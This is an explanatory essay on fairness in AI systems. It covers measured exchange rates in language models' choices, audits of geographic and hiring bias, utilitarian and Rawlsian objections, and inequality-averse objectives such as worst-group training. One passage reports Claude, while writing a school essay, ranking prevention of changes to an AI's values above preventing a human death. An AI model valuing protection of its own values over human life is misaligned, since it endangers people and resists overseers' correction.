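Language models usually choose between outcomes while doing something else a person has asked for, such as writing an essay. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task affects the choice. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from two versions of Llama and one each of Qwen, Mistral and Claude. Each model faced the same pairs of options with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason briefly before answering.

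Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes in one experiment, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and threats to the AI itself. They fitted utilities separately for each task, with "no change" set to zero, and defined the exchange rate between two outcomes as the ratio of their utilities. For the median pair, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. This ratio was 1.69 for the smaller Llama model and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate between money and a human life typically changed by a factor of 1.89.

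The factor of 2.47 cannot be used to correct the ratio of 10 to 1. Trhlik and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, and a ratio of utilities is different from a number of lives read off two curves. The factor also includes some random error because it compares the largest of five estimates with the smallest. But the result makes it doubtful that a model has one fixed exchange rate, and rates based on logarithmic curves are especially sensitive to the difference between the curves. In the invented example, raising that difference from 1.15 to 1.5 would double the rate from 10 to 20.

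The broad order of the outcomes was similar across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Models generally placed saving lives above receiving money and receiving money above going into debt. Rankings of major world events, such as nuclear war, were the most stable. The order within narrower categories changed more, and 61% of outcomes moved significantly in rank between at least two settings. Human life was among the less stable categories. When Claude was writing a school essay, preventing changes to an AI's values ranked above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. This was true for two regions in the video script and none in the other three settings.

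It is therefore reasonable to conclude that these models consistently rank a catastrophe as worse than a small debt. The evidence is much weaker for estimates of how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another, the part of the result most relevant to inequality.

### Rankings of countries

Trhlik and colleagues also re-examined a large audit of geographic bias. *The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million questions that required it to choose between two places, such as which country is safer or has smarter people. The audit covered 197 countries, as well as states, cities and neighbourhoods, and scored a place higher than another only if the model chose it whichever was listed first.

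The rankings tended to favour richer, Western places. On the question of where people are smarter, the model put every high-income country in the top category and African countries other than Tunisia and South Africa in the middle or lower. About 16% of comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common on insulting questions, such as those about stupidity or ugliness, and least common on questions about safety, corruption or political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that human feedback taught the model to avoid insulting people but not to avoid ranking their societies.

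They regard this bias as an intrinsic feature of generative AI. Later results suggest that at least its direction is not fixed. Trhlik and colleagues tested models on 15 countries and six traits, four of which were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes". On those four, the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models favoured the Global South, although their developers are French, Chinese and American. Compared with its own average, every model shifted towards the South when writing a video script and towards the North when it had no task. Questions asked without a task, like those in the original audit, therefore produce results near the northern end of each model's range.

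These shifts were larger than ordinary variation would explain. In the larger Llama model, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10% and changing the randomness of the output did so in about 5%. A lean towards the South is also a bias, because an unbiased model would have no consistent favourite on a question such as which country has more beautiful people.

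### From stated choices to decisions about applicants

Choosing between two described outcomes is different from deciding about a person. A model that screens job applications reads an applicant's file and follows the employer's instructions. It does not have to trade lives between countries. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' choices carried over to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence of consistency, but only across hypothetical questions.

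*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests hiring decisions more directly. Economists detect discrimination by employers by sending out matched CVs under names that suggest different races and comparing the responses. The study adapts this method to language models, using 24,024 paired job postings for each of 14 models released over three years, starting with GPT-3.5. The direction of racial bias reversed between generations. Only one model favoured names that suggested a White applicant, and it also favoured men's names. Models that favoured Black-sounding names tended to favour women's names too. An employer therefore cannot assume that an audit of an older model applies to its replacement, or that a newer model is unbiased because the old bias has gone.

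*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the choice of audit test can affect the measured result about as much as the applicant's demographic group does. Employers would learn more from testing a model with their own instructions, job adverts and application forms than from a published score.

Dialect, like a name, can signal race in an application. Yang cites a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which found that models trained on human preferences can be prejudiced against African American Language without showing it openly. An audit that changed only the name on a CV written in standard English would miss this prejudice. To detect it, the employer would also have to submit the same cover letter in both dialects.

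## Arguments against maximising total utility, and the replies

An average loss, a count of life-years and a tally of raters' votes each sum a quantity over people and weight every unit equally. Utilitarianism is the moral theory that most directly supports this practice, and it combines three claims. The first, consequentialism, is that actions should be judged only by their outcomes. The second, welfarism, is that outcomes should be judged only by people's welfare, or utility. The third is that different people's utilities should be combined by adding them. A critic can reject one claim and keep the others, and the remedy for an automated system depends on which claim is at fault.

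### The case for adding up welfare

Utilitarians start from impartiality, the idea that nobody's welfare matters more than anyone else's. In Jeremy Bentham's day this set them against moral theories that ranked people by birth. But impartiality alone does not require maximising total welfare, since a planner who made everyone equally well off would be impartial too. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for using the sum in 1955. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains his argument using three premises.

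1. Each person's good obeys expected utility theory. We can give every outcome a utility number so that the value of a gamble for that person is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The moral ranking of outcomes and gambles obeys the same theory.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Philosophers call this ex ante Pareto.

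Harsanyi proved that overall value must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = Σ wᵢuᵢ.

To see why, suppose a city is considering rent grants for two tenants, Ruth and Omar. Under the first plan it tosses a coin and gives grants to both or to neither. Under the second, the coin decides which one of them gets a grant. Each tenant has a 50% chance under either plan, so the plans are equally good for Ruth and equally good for Omar. By the third premise they are equally good overall. If V is overall value, and giving no grants has a value of zero, then

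½ × V(both) = ½ × V(Ruth only) + ½ × V(Omar only)

so the value of helping both is the value of helping Ruth plus the value of helping Omar.

The same example shows where an egalitarian can disagree with Harsanyi. The two tenants always end up with equal grants under the first plan and never do under the second. Anyone who thinks this equality makes the first plan better must reject ex ante Pareto. Some philosophers reject it for gambles but keep it for outcomes that are certain.

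So far, the weights could be unequal. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make them equal by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen pointed out a gap between this result and utilitarianism. Harsanyi's utility numbers come from how good gambles are for people, and they may not rise in proportion to well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with nothing have about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. Maximising total utility would then favour people who are worse off. To justify maximising total well-being instead, a utilitarian must also assume that a gamble is exactly as good for someone as getting its average well-being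 for certain. A coin toss that would either double or destroy everything good in your life would then be just as good for you as keeping what you have, which few people believe.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that well-being may have no definite scale until we choose one, and that a scale based on gambles is a reasonable choice. This is a good answer to the charge that Harsanyi changed the subject. It also means that "equal weight for equal gains" has no fixed meaning until we choose the scale, much as we can't infer welfare weights from a lender's decisions until we assume a utility function.

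A simpler utilitarian reply to worries about inequality is that an extra dollar generally does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, so maximising total utility usually favours sharing money more evenly. In *Utilitarianism Is a Form of Egalitarianism*, Venkatesh (2025) imagines giving 500 dollars each to Jeff Bezos, who would not notice it, a professor, who might book a nicer hotel, and a factory worker in Bangladesh, who could put another child through school. Similarly, studies within countries typically find that reported well-being and health rise more slowly as income grows.

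Venkatesh adds that being poorer than the people around you seems to do harm of its own. Health worsens with each step down the social scale, even among people with secure jobs and decent housing, so a lack of basic necessities cannot be the whole explanation. If he is right, the usual calculation understates the case for redistribution, because it counts what a transfer buys for the poor household but not the harm that narrowing the gap removes.

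### One person's loss and another's gain

A patient can sensibly accept a painful operation to gain years of health, because the same person experiences both. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, where one person may suffer the pain and another enjoy the health. He concluded that they do not take seriously the distinction between persons. Suppose a new rule for the invented city's rent programme would give 900 households 1 unit of welfare each and take 80 units from each of 10 others. Total welfare would rise by 100 units, but the 10 households would receive none of the 900 units gained.

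This is an objection to adding up welfare across people. Someone can accept it and still judge policies by their effects on welfare, for instance by refusing to let small gains to many people outweigh a very large loss to one.

One reply is that every policy leaves someone worse off than they would be under another policy. With 200 places and 1,000 applicants, the city has to weigh some households' claims against others', so respecting the distinction between persons cannot mean avoiding all trade-offs. Rawls's defenders need to explain which trade-offs it rules out.

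Utilitarians also reply that a policy that produces winners and losers can be in everyone's interest before the outcome is known. *The Equality Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) describes two people who would both rationally prefer a gamble with an unequal result to a guaranteed equal share, because the gamble has the higher expected well-being. An egalitarian who forbids the gamble acts against the interests of both.

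The reply that people would have accepted the gamble depends on their all facing the same odds. Suppose a city makes 20 decisions, and in each one nine-tenths of residents gain 1 unit apiece while the other tenth lose 5 units apiece. If the losers are a random tenth each time, every resident can expect to gain 8 units over the 20 decisions. If they are the same tenth each time, each of them loses 100 units and everyone else gains 20, although the average gain is still 8. Structural inequality tends to produce the second pattern, because the household with the thin credit file is often also the one with the long bus ride and few recorded diagnoses.

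Harsanyi also argued, for such cases, that a rational and sympathetic observer with an equal chance of being anyone would maximise average utility. Rawls used a similar thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be, and concluded that they would not choose to maximise the average. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, doubts that such thought experiments settle much, because it is unclear what people would choose, and not obvious that a cautious choice made in imagined ignorance should bind people who know their actual positions.

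### A disabled person's share

Sen's own criticism of maximising total utility concerns how people turn resources into welfare. As in the example of Ana and Ben, a planner who maximises total utility with equal weights distributes money so that the last dollar each person receives adds the same amount of utility. If everyone had the same utility function, this rule would also make everyone equally well off. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity" because the equality is a side effect that disappears when people's utility functions differ.

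Suppose two people share 500 dollars. One has a disability and gets half as much utility as the other from any given income. Let the disabled person's utility be ½√x and the other person's √y, where x and y are their shares. When y = 4x, an extra dollar adds the same utility whoever gets it.

| Rule | Disabled person's share | Other person's share | Utilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise total utility | 100 | 400 | 5 and 20 | 25 |
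| Equal money | 250 | 250 | 7.9 and 15.8 | 23.7 |
| Equal utility | 400 | 100 | 10 and 10 | 20 |

The disabled person would be worse off even with half the money, and maximising total utility would take most of that half away. Quality-adjusted life-years can similarly disadvantage disabled people, because a permanent disability lowers the measured benefit of saving someone's life.

Sen does not claim that disability always makes money less useful. If the disabled person instead had to spend the first 100 dollars on equipment and then benefited from the rest as the other person does, the utilities would be √(x − 100) and √y. The total would be highest with 300 dollars for the disabled person and 200 for the other. A utilitarian can fairly answer that many real disabilities are like this, and that a wheelchair does more good for someone who cannot walk than the same money does for someone who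 can. Sen's point is that utilitarianism does not guarantee the disabled person a larger share, because their claim depends on how efficiently they turn money into utility and not on how badly off they are overall.

Venkatesh mentions that the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth thought that classes of people, including men and women, differed in their utility functions, and concluded that utilitarianism justified privileges of birth and sex. An automated system that learned from data how much each group benefits per dollar could reach similar conclusions without anyone holding Edgeworth's views. For example, a job-training programme may raise wages less for people whom employers discriminate against, and a system that maximised total wage gains would give them fewer places.

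MacAskill and colleagues suspect that many objections to unequal welfare come from confusing well-being with the things we are used to dividing, like money, which do less good the more of them someone has. A unit of well-being is by definition worth the same to whoever gets it. This suggestion may explain some people's reactions to abstract numbers, but it does little to answer Sen's example, which is about dividing money.

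Venkatesh offers a different defence, using the example of a wealthy man whose terrible migraines make his life go worse than that of the woman who cleans his office. She is poor and faces discrimination, but is healthy and happy. If equality meant equal well-being, it would count in favour of cutting her wages to increase his income, and hardly any egalitarian wants that. Venkatesh concludes that a theory can be egalitarian without valuing equal well-being. The case does show that equal well-being is a poor account of what egalitarian movements want, but it does not answer Sen's objection to maximising total utility, because Sen's disabled person starts with less welfare and ends up with less money as well.

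The problem here comes from adding up people's utilities, and a designer can respond by combining them differently, for example by giving priority to the worst off. Rawls's own rule would not help, because he measured advantage by "primary goods" such as income, rights and opportunities. In Sen's example, the money would be divided equally regardless of the disability. Sen thinks this is too harsh, and that it fails to account for ordinary differences in health, climate and working conditions as well as rare hard cases.

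### When deprived people ask for less

Sen then supposes that the disabled person is as content as everyone else, because of a cheerful temperament, religious faith or low expectations. Neither maximising total utility nor equalising utility now gives this person any special claim, although they still cannot get up the stairs. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that have shrunk to fit someone's circumstances.

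When people have grown used to poor conditions, a model that relies on their survey ratings can rank their needs too low. Suppose a city asks tenants to rate their housing from 0 to 10, both as it is now and as they expect it to be after repairs. A family that has lived with damp for years answers 6 and 7. A family that recently moved into an identical flat from a better one answers 2 and 7. A model that maximises the gain in ratings repairs the second family's flat first, because its measured gain is 5 rather than 1, even though the first family has breathed the damp for longer.

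This objection concerns the measure of utility. Giving more weight to low scores would make the error worse if it raised the priority of people who complain, so the remedy is to measure something else. Sen proposes measuring basic capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do, such as move around or eat adequately. For example, an official can check whether a flat is damp without asking how the family living there feels about it.

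Utilitarians can accept much of this. Venkatesh notes that they need not commit to any particular account of well-being and that people can be mistaken about their own well-being. A utilitarian could therefore sum an objective measure, but somebody else must then decide what is good for the family. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, warn that otherwise enlightened philosophers have a long history of presuming to know what is best for others, including under colonialism. Asking people about their circumstances as well as their satisfaction is a reasonable compromise, though it doesn't settle how much each answer should count.

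Another objection, made by Rawls, is that if people enjoy discriminating against others, a utilitarian must count their pleasure along with every other. A utilitarian can exclude such pleasures, but Sen replies that doing so means giving up welfarism, because the source of a satisfaction then matters as well as its strength. Developers who train a system on clicks or ratings have to decide which preferences it should not learn.

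### Preferences as a target for AI

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies these doubts to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Some researchers cite Harsanyi's theorem as a reason for AI to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's preferences. Besides the three premises above, their version of the argument requires that everyone agree on the probabilities and that each person be able to rank every pair of outcomes. People often cannot rank a career against a friendship, and the theorem provides no way to compare one person's preferences with another's.

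Developers also collect answers that measure something other than welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Most say yes, which may be good evidence that they would enjoy it but is poor evidence that the chatbot should do it. When raters judge whether a reply is harmful, they apply a standard rather than report a preference. If 95 of 100 raters do not recognise an antisemitic trope, training on the average rating teaches the model that the trope is harmless, and the ratings from the five who recognise it look like random error.

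Developers do not combine the answers into a utilitarian sum either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that training on many people's comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60 raters rank three replies A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Reply A beats B by 60 to 40, but A wins 60% of all its comparisons and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, though it would rank A first if the developer left out C. A measure of how much good A and B do should not depend on whether C was in the set.

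Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing aggregate preferences with norms suited to each system's role, which the people affected would negotiate or could at least reasonably accept. Copyright holders might have a veto over copying, and judgments about a harm might give more weight to raters from the groups most exposed to it. Preferences would remain useful as evidence about these norms.

A utilitarian can reasonably reply that negotiated norms might be the procedure that produces the most welfare, which would make Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' practical proposals compatible with utilitarianism. This reply relies on a distinction they draw themselves, between the procedure a system follows and the standard by which we judge the results. But they also reject the utilitarian standard, because they doubt that people will ever agree on a single scale for ranking all outcomes, and think agreement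 on limited rules is much easier.

Agreements can also be unfair where power is unequal. A tenant may sign a lease because the alternative is sleeping in a car, and a company can negotiate with users who have no other service available. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that fair agreement depends on political and economic conditions that do not yet exist. They sometimes appeal to what people would agree to instead of what those people have agreed to, but someone has to decide what that would be, and that person's views will influence the answer.

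### How positions arise and who holds power

Two hypothetical cities give rent aid to the same households, with the same effect on everyone's welfare. In one, tenants elect the board that designs the ranking, and anyone can appeal. In the other, a landlords' association designs it and hears no appeals. Total utility is the same in both cities, and so is any other measure based only on people's final welfare.

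Iris Marion Young's theory can distinguish between these cities. As Branford and Kraft explain, she divides injustice into oppression, which limits people's ability to develop and express themselves, and domination, which shuts them out of decisions about their own lives. The second city's tenants are dominated even if the landlords happen to choose well. Maeve McKeown's categories also depend on a harm's history. Total utility gives the same weight to a harm that nobody foresaw and an equal harm that officials knew about and left alone, although only the second is avoidable in her sense.

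Branford and Kraft find a similar problem among AI researchers. Anyone may publish a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, but a few well-funded institutions largely determine which ones count. Researchers who work on less widely spoken languages can therefore take part without much say in what the field treats as progress. Adding those languages to an existing benchmark could raise the measured quality of service for their speakers without giving them any say over what makes a good answer.

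Utilitarians reply that power matters because of what it does to people. Venkatesh argues that they have reason to oppose hierarchies of rank and wealth because these harm well-being, and that some rival egalitarian theories also depend on facts about such harm. A landlords' association that answers to no one will probably stop choosing well eventually, and a forecast that includes those years will show higher total utility under the elected board.

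This reply answers much of the objection, but few organisations make such forecasts, and it gives no reason to object to a benevolent master whose subjects are content. A consequentialist who dislikes that result can drop welfarism and count self-government as part of a good outcome. McKeown's point about responsibility goes further, since it concerns what people did or failed to do as well as the resulting state of the world. In either case, the remedy takes more than a better formula. It includes giving the people a system scores some authority over its target and threshold, and requiring those in charge to correct the harms they discover.

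It is also hard to say how much past inequality a single organisation must correct. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes how Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost in 2016. An investigation found that Black residents were less than half as likely as White residents to live in the chosen areas. Narayanan calls the purely cost-based approach unjust because it perpetuates inequalities that began with segregation and unequal incomes. But he thinks the public, rather than scholars with a fairness definition, should decide how much of the gap Amazon must close.

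### Rights and what the state owes each person

Card and Smith write the consequentialist's rule as a choice of the action a, from a set of possible actions A, whose consequences have the greatest value v:

a* = argmax v(cₐ), for a in A

A right removes actions from the set of options, A, before anyone compares their values, whereas a penalty only lowers an action's value. If jailing an innocent person carries a penalty of 1,000 units, a plan that gains 1,001 units by doing so still goes ahead. A right against such jailing would rule the plan out however large the gain. The objection is therefore to consequentialism as such, and no choice of weights or welfare metric can answer it.

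Equal pay is a less dramatic example. A woman can demand the same wage as her male colleagues because she does the same work. Sen points out that she does not need to show that she is less happy than they are, or that paying her more would raise total utility.

Consequentialists answer that critics usually count too few consequences. Killing one patient to save five looks efficient only if we ignore what would happen to hospitals if doctors adopted the practice. Rule consequentialists account for such effects by choosing the set of rules with the best overall results, which will probably include firm protections for individuals. They also ask their opponents where the list of forbidden actions comes from, and why anyone should respect it when that makes things worse for everybody. Defenders of rights find it hard to give a general answer, though they can reply that by a right they mean a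 protection that doesn't depend on whether respecting it has the best results.

Pretrial detention is a test case for both positions. ProPublica's audit of the COMPAS risk score drew wide attention to a racial gap in false positives, and Narayanan asks what we should think if there had been no gap. Suppose 30% of the people in each group who would not reoffend are flagged and jailed. Comparing the groups would reveal no problem, but the state would still be jailing people for crimes they have not committed, perhaps with no real chance to challenge the score. Narayanan complains that comparing groups has drawn attention away from what the state owes any defendant, though he does not claim to settle whether such detention is legitimate.

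Narayanan describes the same problem in hiring, where a video-interview tool gave a candidate much higher scores when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. If a bookshelf helps every group equally, the tool can pass a bias audit while judging candidates on something unrelated to the job. As far as he knows, vendors of such tools have never allowed independent tests of whether the tools predict job performance.

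Weighing harms and benefits can sometimes lead to the same conclusion as appealing to rights. Narayanan cites work by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short spells in jail so bad that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and no existing risk tool can identify people who pose such a risk. A consequentialist who counts the defendant's liberty should therefore release nearly everyone whom the tools flag. But if someone built a tool accurate enough to meet that standard, the consequentialist would have to support detaining the people it flagged, while someone who thinks the state may punish only past crimes would still object.

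Fairness rules in machine learning borrow from both traditions. Card and Smith observe that a ban on using race as an input restricts A regardless of results, as a right does. A requirement of equal error rates looks more consequentialist, but it considers only the people the system scores, only the immediate decision and only one statistic, so loans can satisfy a parity rule and later ruin the borrowers. A broader consequentialism would be a better guide than these rules where someone can forecast the effects. If the complaint is that the state may not treat anyone this way, the remedy is to limit the system's uses, provide a real right of appeal, or sometimes not build it.

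### Whether Rawls's theory can deal with race

Many AI researchers who are dissatisfied with total utility turn to Rawls. His theory requires equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity for everyone, and its difference principle allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, objects that researchers misapply this principle when they treat a racial group or a sex as "the worst off". Rawls meant the people with the least income and wealth. A lending model that minimises the refusal rate of the worse-off racial group therefore does not apply the difference principle, though it may be a good idea.

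Silva also argues that Rawls's theory is ill-equipped to deal with racism and sexism because it abstracts from structural power. To explain this power, he adapts an exercise by Jane Elliott, an Iowa teacher who divided her class by eye colour after the murder of Martin Luther King and told the children that blue-eyed people were better. Silva imagines that she also seats the brown-eyed children in a back corner. After some weeks, the teacher is so used to looking elsewhere that she never notices a clever girl in the corner raising her hand, even though she has not decided to ignore her. On Silva's reading, Rawls would call the classroom unjust because it fails to realise his principles, but would have nothing particular to say about the hierarchy of eye colour.

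The philosopher Charles Mills had made a related criticism. He argued that the principles Rawls worked out for an ideally just society do not establish how an actual society should repair past racial injustices. He was replying to Tommie Shelby, who thought that fair equality of opportunity could do much to repair them. Mills objected that this principle was designed for a society without a racist past and cannot simply be reused as a principle of repair.

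Rawlsians can answer with the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory, which A. John Simmons has defended. Rawls's non-ideal theory is meant to move a whole society towards justice by steps that are morally permissible, politically feasible and likely to work. Removing injustices one at a time is not its purpose, since fixing one in isolation may set back progress on the others. Silva argues that this reply is a concession, because if the aim is the long-run ideal, Rawls could permit a society to leave racism alone for now, or even to introduce a new form of it on the way.

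That inference is weaker than it looks. The steps have to be morally permissible, and this condition may exclude new forms of racism, although Simmons admits that Rawls left it vague. A hiring model that marks down women's CVs also plainly conflicts with fair equality of opportunity, so a Rawlsian can condemn it without any theory of structural power. Mills's criticism is harder to answer, because we can know that a rule is unjust without knowing who should repair the damage or how.

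Silva prefers Young's theory partly because it explains habits that nobody notices. He stresses meetings where people compare experiences and name what happens to them. This matters for AI because an auditor can test only for patterns someone has thought to look for. But Young's theory gives no method for dividing 200 places among 1,000 households, while Rawls's principles at least require whoever sets the rule to justify it to those who end up with the least.

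Rawls intended his principles for the "basic structure" of society, which includes its constitution and main economic institutions. Silva notes that Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who writes on AI, has argued that AI is now part of that structure. Gabriel's argument is most convincing for something like a national benefits system, which helps determine what millions of people have to live on. It is much less clear that Rawls's principles should govern the error rates of a single company's model.

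## Objectives that give more weight to the worst off

A designer who objects to simply adding up people's welfare can still use a single formula that combines it differently. Economists have a family of such formulas, ranging from the plain sum to a rule that depends only on the welfare of the worst-off person.

### From the sum to the worst-off person

Suppose the invented city has to choose between two housing policies. The first leaves everyone with a welfare of 45. The second leaves half the residents at 80 and half at 20, which gives a higher average of 50.

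The isoelastic welfare function, which the economist Anthony Atkinson used in 1970 to measure income inequality, is

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−e) / (1 − e)

Here uᵢ is person i's welfare, which must be positive, and e is inequality aversion, which is zero or more. When e = 0, W is the plain sum. When e = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use Σ ln uᵢ instead. Maximising that is the same as maximising the product of everyone's welfare, called the Nash product. As e grows without limit, only the lowest welfare matters, and the rule is called maximin.

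To compare the policies, we can find the level of welfare that, if everybody had it, would be as good as the 80/20 split. For e = 0.5, this is the square of the average of the square roots. The square roots of 80 and 20 are about 8.94 and 4.47. Their average is about 6.71, and its square is 45, so the two policies tie exactly.

| Inequality aversion | Equal level as good as 80/20 | Better policy | Weight at 20 relative to weight at 80 |
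|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0 (sum) | 50 | 80/20 | 1 |
| e = 0.5 | 45 | Tie | 2 |
| e = 1 (Nash product) | 40 | Everyone at 45 | 4 |
| e = 2 | 32 | Everyone at 45 | 16 |
| e → ∞ (maximin) | 20 | Everyone at 45 | No limit |

The last column shows how much a small gain counts for someone at 20 compared with someone at 80. This ratio is (80/20)^e, or 4^e.

### The priority view

In the 1990s the philosopher Derek Parfit described a moral theory that fits these weights, which he called the priority view. It holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. A utilitarian already has a reason to give a spare dollar to a poor household, because the dollar does more good there. The priority view adds a second reason, because a unit of welfare also counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. The weights once allowed in American cost-benefit analysis reflected only the first reason.

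Parfit stressed that priority depends on how badly off someone is in absolute terms. He compared this to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone lives in the valley. The view therefore avoids the levelling-down objection. If the city reduced everyone at 80 to 20 and helped nobody, W would fall for any finite e, but the change would satisfy a constraint on the gap between the two halves.

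Like egalitarianism, the view can rule out a gamble that is in everyone's interest. If a fair coin decided which half of the city each resident would be in, everyone would have an expected welfare of 50, but a planner with e = 1 would choose a welfare of 45 for everyone instead.

### Why this family

Other formulas could also favour people with less, but *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) sets out conditions that only this family meets. Raising anyone's welfare must improve the result, and who has which level must not matter. Small changes in welfare must not cause sudden jumps in the result. The choice between two options must not depend on people whose welfare is the same under both, and it must not change when everyone's welfare is multiplied by the same number.

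Any formula that meets these conditions ranks outcomes by a sum of the logarithms of people's welfare or of their welfare levels raised to the same power. If a transfer that narrows the gap between two people and keeps the total the same must never lower an outcome's ranking, then e cannot be negative. The conditions do not fix the value of e, and someone can reasonably reject one of them. An egalitarian who cares how people's welfare compares will reject the condition about people whose welfare stays the same.

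### Putting welfare into the objective

Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, describe two ways to use such a function, W. A developer can add it to the training objective, minimising loss − λ × W, where λ sets the weight of welfare relative to accuracy. Or the developer can train the most accurate model possible and then choose the decisions that maximise W given its predictions.

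In the mortgage example, an applicant's utility is the chance of repayment multiplied by the size of the loan. Suppose a bank has $100,000 to lend, and two applicants with repayment chances of 90% and 60% each want all of it.

| Objective | Loan to first applicant | Loan to second applicant | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100,000 | 0 | 90,000 and 0 |
| Nash product | 50,000 | 50,000 | 45,000 and 30,000 |
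| Maximin | 40,000 | 60,000 | 36,000 and 36,000 |

Maximin gives the larger loan to the applicant who is more likely to default, but this measure of utility leaves out the harm of defaulting. With the credit-score changes that Liu and colleagues assumed, someone with a 60% chance of repaying can expect to lose 15 points, so this applicant might be better off with no loan. Raising e makes the effect of this omission larger. Keeping prediction and decision separate at least lets outsiders dispute the utility measure and the value of e without retraining the model.

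### Worst-group training

Most work in machine learning applies maximin to groups instead of individuals. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or worst-group training, chooses the model h that minimises

max over g of L_g(h)

where L_g(h) is the average loss in group g. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) credits the method to a 2020 paper by Shiori Sagawa and colleagues. The developer needs to know each person's group during training, but the finished model can work without that information.

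The training program gives each group a weight. After every few steps, it multiplies each weight by a number that rises with the group's loss, commonly exp(γ × loss), and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with weights of 50% each, the model misjudges nobody in the first group and 10% of the second, and γ is 0.1 per percentage point. The program multiplies the second group's weight by e¹, about 2.7, and rescaling makes the weights 27% and 73%. Training then concentrates on the second group until its loss falls or another group's loss overtakes it.

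For the city's flat renters and mobile-home residents, this objective gives a cutoff of 45, which cuts the worst group's error from 10% to 5% and raises the average error from 1% to 5%. No method can have a lower average loss on the training records than one that minimises average loss. The objective's effect on average loss for new records has to be measured.

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, compared the two objectives on medical data. One task was to predict cardiovascular disease in 17,005 adults from the American health survey that also supplied the diabetes data, grouped by how much of the assessment they had completed. Worst-group training raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 65.0% to 66.5%. Among 920 patients at four heart hospitals, it raised the figure from 64.4% to 65.9%. These gains are small,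 but the reported gaps between groups imply that the best-served group lost no accuracy, going from 70.9% to 72.3% in the survey and staying at 77.3% in the hospitals.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tests its own variant of worst-group training on the Adult census records, with a shift in education between the training and test data. The variant had an average accuracy of 71.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 61.3%, both the highest of the methods compared. In the paper's experiments, average-loss training did very badly on minority groups, with worst-group accuracy close to zero. Worst-group training did not lower average accuracy on this test because average-loss training is tuned to the mix of people in its training records and loses that advantage when the mix changes. If the population stays the same, a loss like the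 city's four points remains possible.

### Losses are not negative welfare

Converting a model's losses into welfare by subtracting them from some maximum can change which model an objective favours. Suppose one model misjudges 5% of each of two groups, while another misjudges 1% of the first and 8% of the second. The second model's accuracy is 99% for one group and 92% for the other, which looks nearly equal, and the Nash product of the accuracies favours that model. But its error rate is eight times as high for the second group as for the first. If a developer squares the error rates before averaging them, which gives large errors extra weight, the first model scores better.

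Cousins therefore applies the conditions directly to losses and calls the result malfare. Malfare measures form a parallel family, ranging from the average loss to the worst group's loss. The two approaches are guaranteed to agree only when the developer uses the plain average or the worst group.

Malfare is also easier to estimate from limited data. If the estimate of each group's loss is off by at most 2 points, so is the estimate of malfare. The Nash product has no such guarantee. Suppose one group's welfare is 1 and another's is 0 but is estimated at 0.01. The geometric mean, which is the equal level for e = 1, is then estimated at 0.1 instead of 0, an error ten times as large as the one in the second group's welfare.

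### Who counts as the worst off

Under maximin, one person's welfare can determine the choice for everyone. A planner using maximin would reject a policy that raised the welfare of 999 people from 50 to 80 if it also lowered the worst-off person's welfare from 20 to 19. A planner with e = 1 would accept that policy, but could not rank policies that leave someone's welfare at zero, because the product of everyone's welfare is then zero whatever happens to the others.

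When the worst off are identified by group, noise can make a small group look worse off than it is. If a model's true error rate is 20% in every group, a group with only 25 test records will often show a rate of 12% or 28% by chance. Worst-group training may then give most of the weight to a group that the model serves no worse than the rest.

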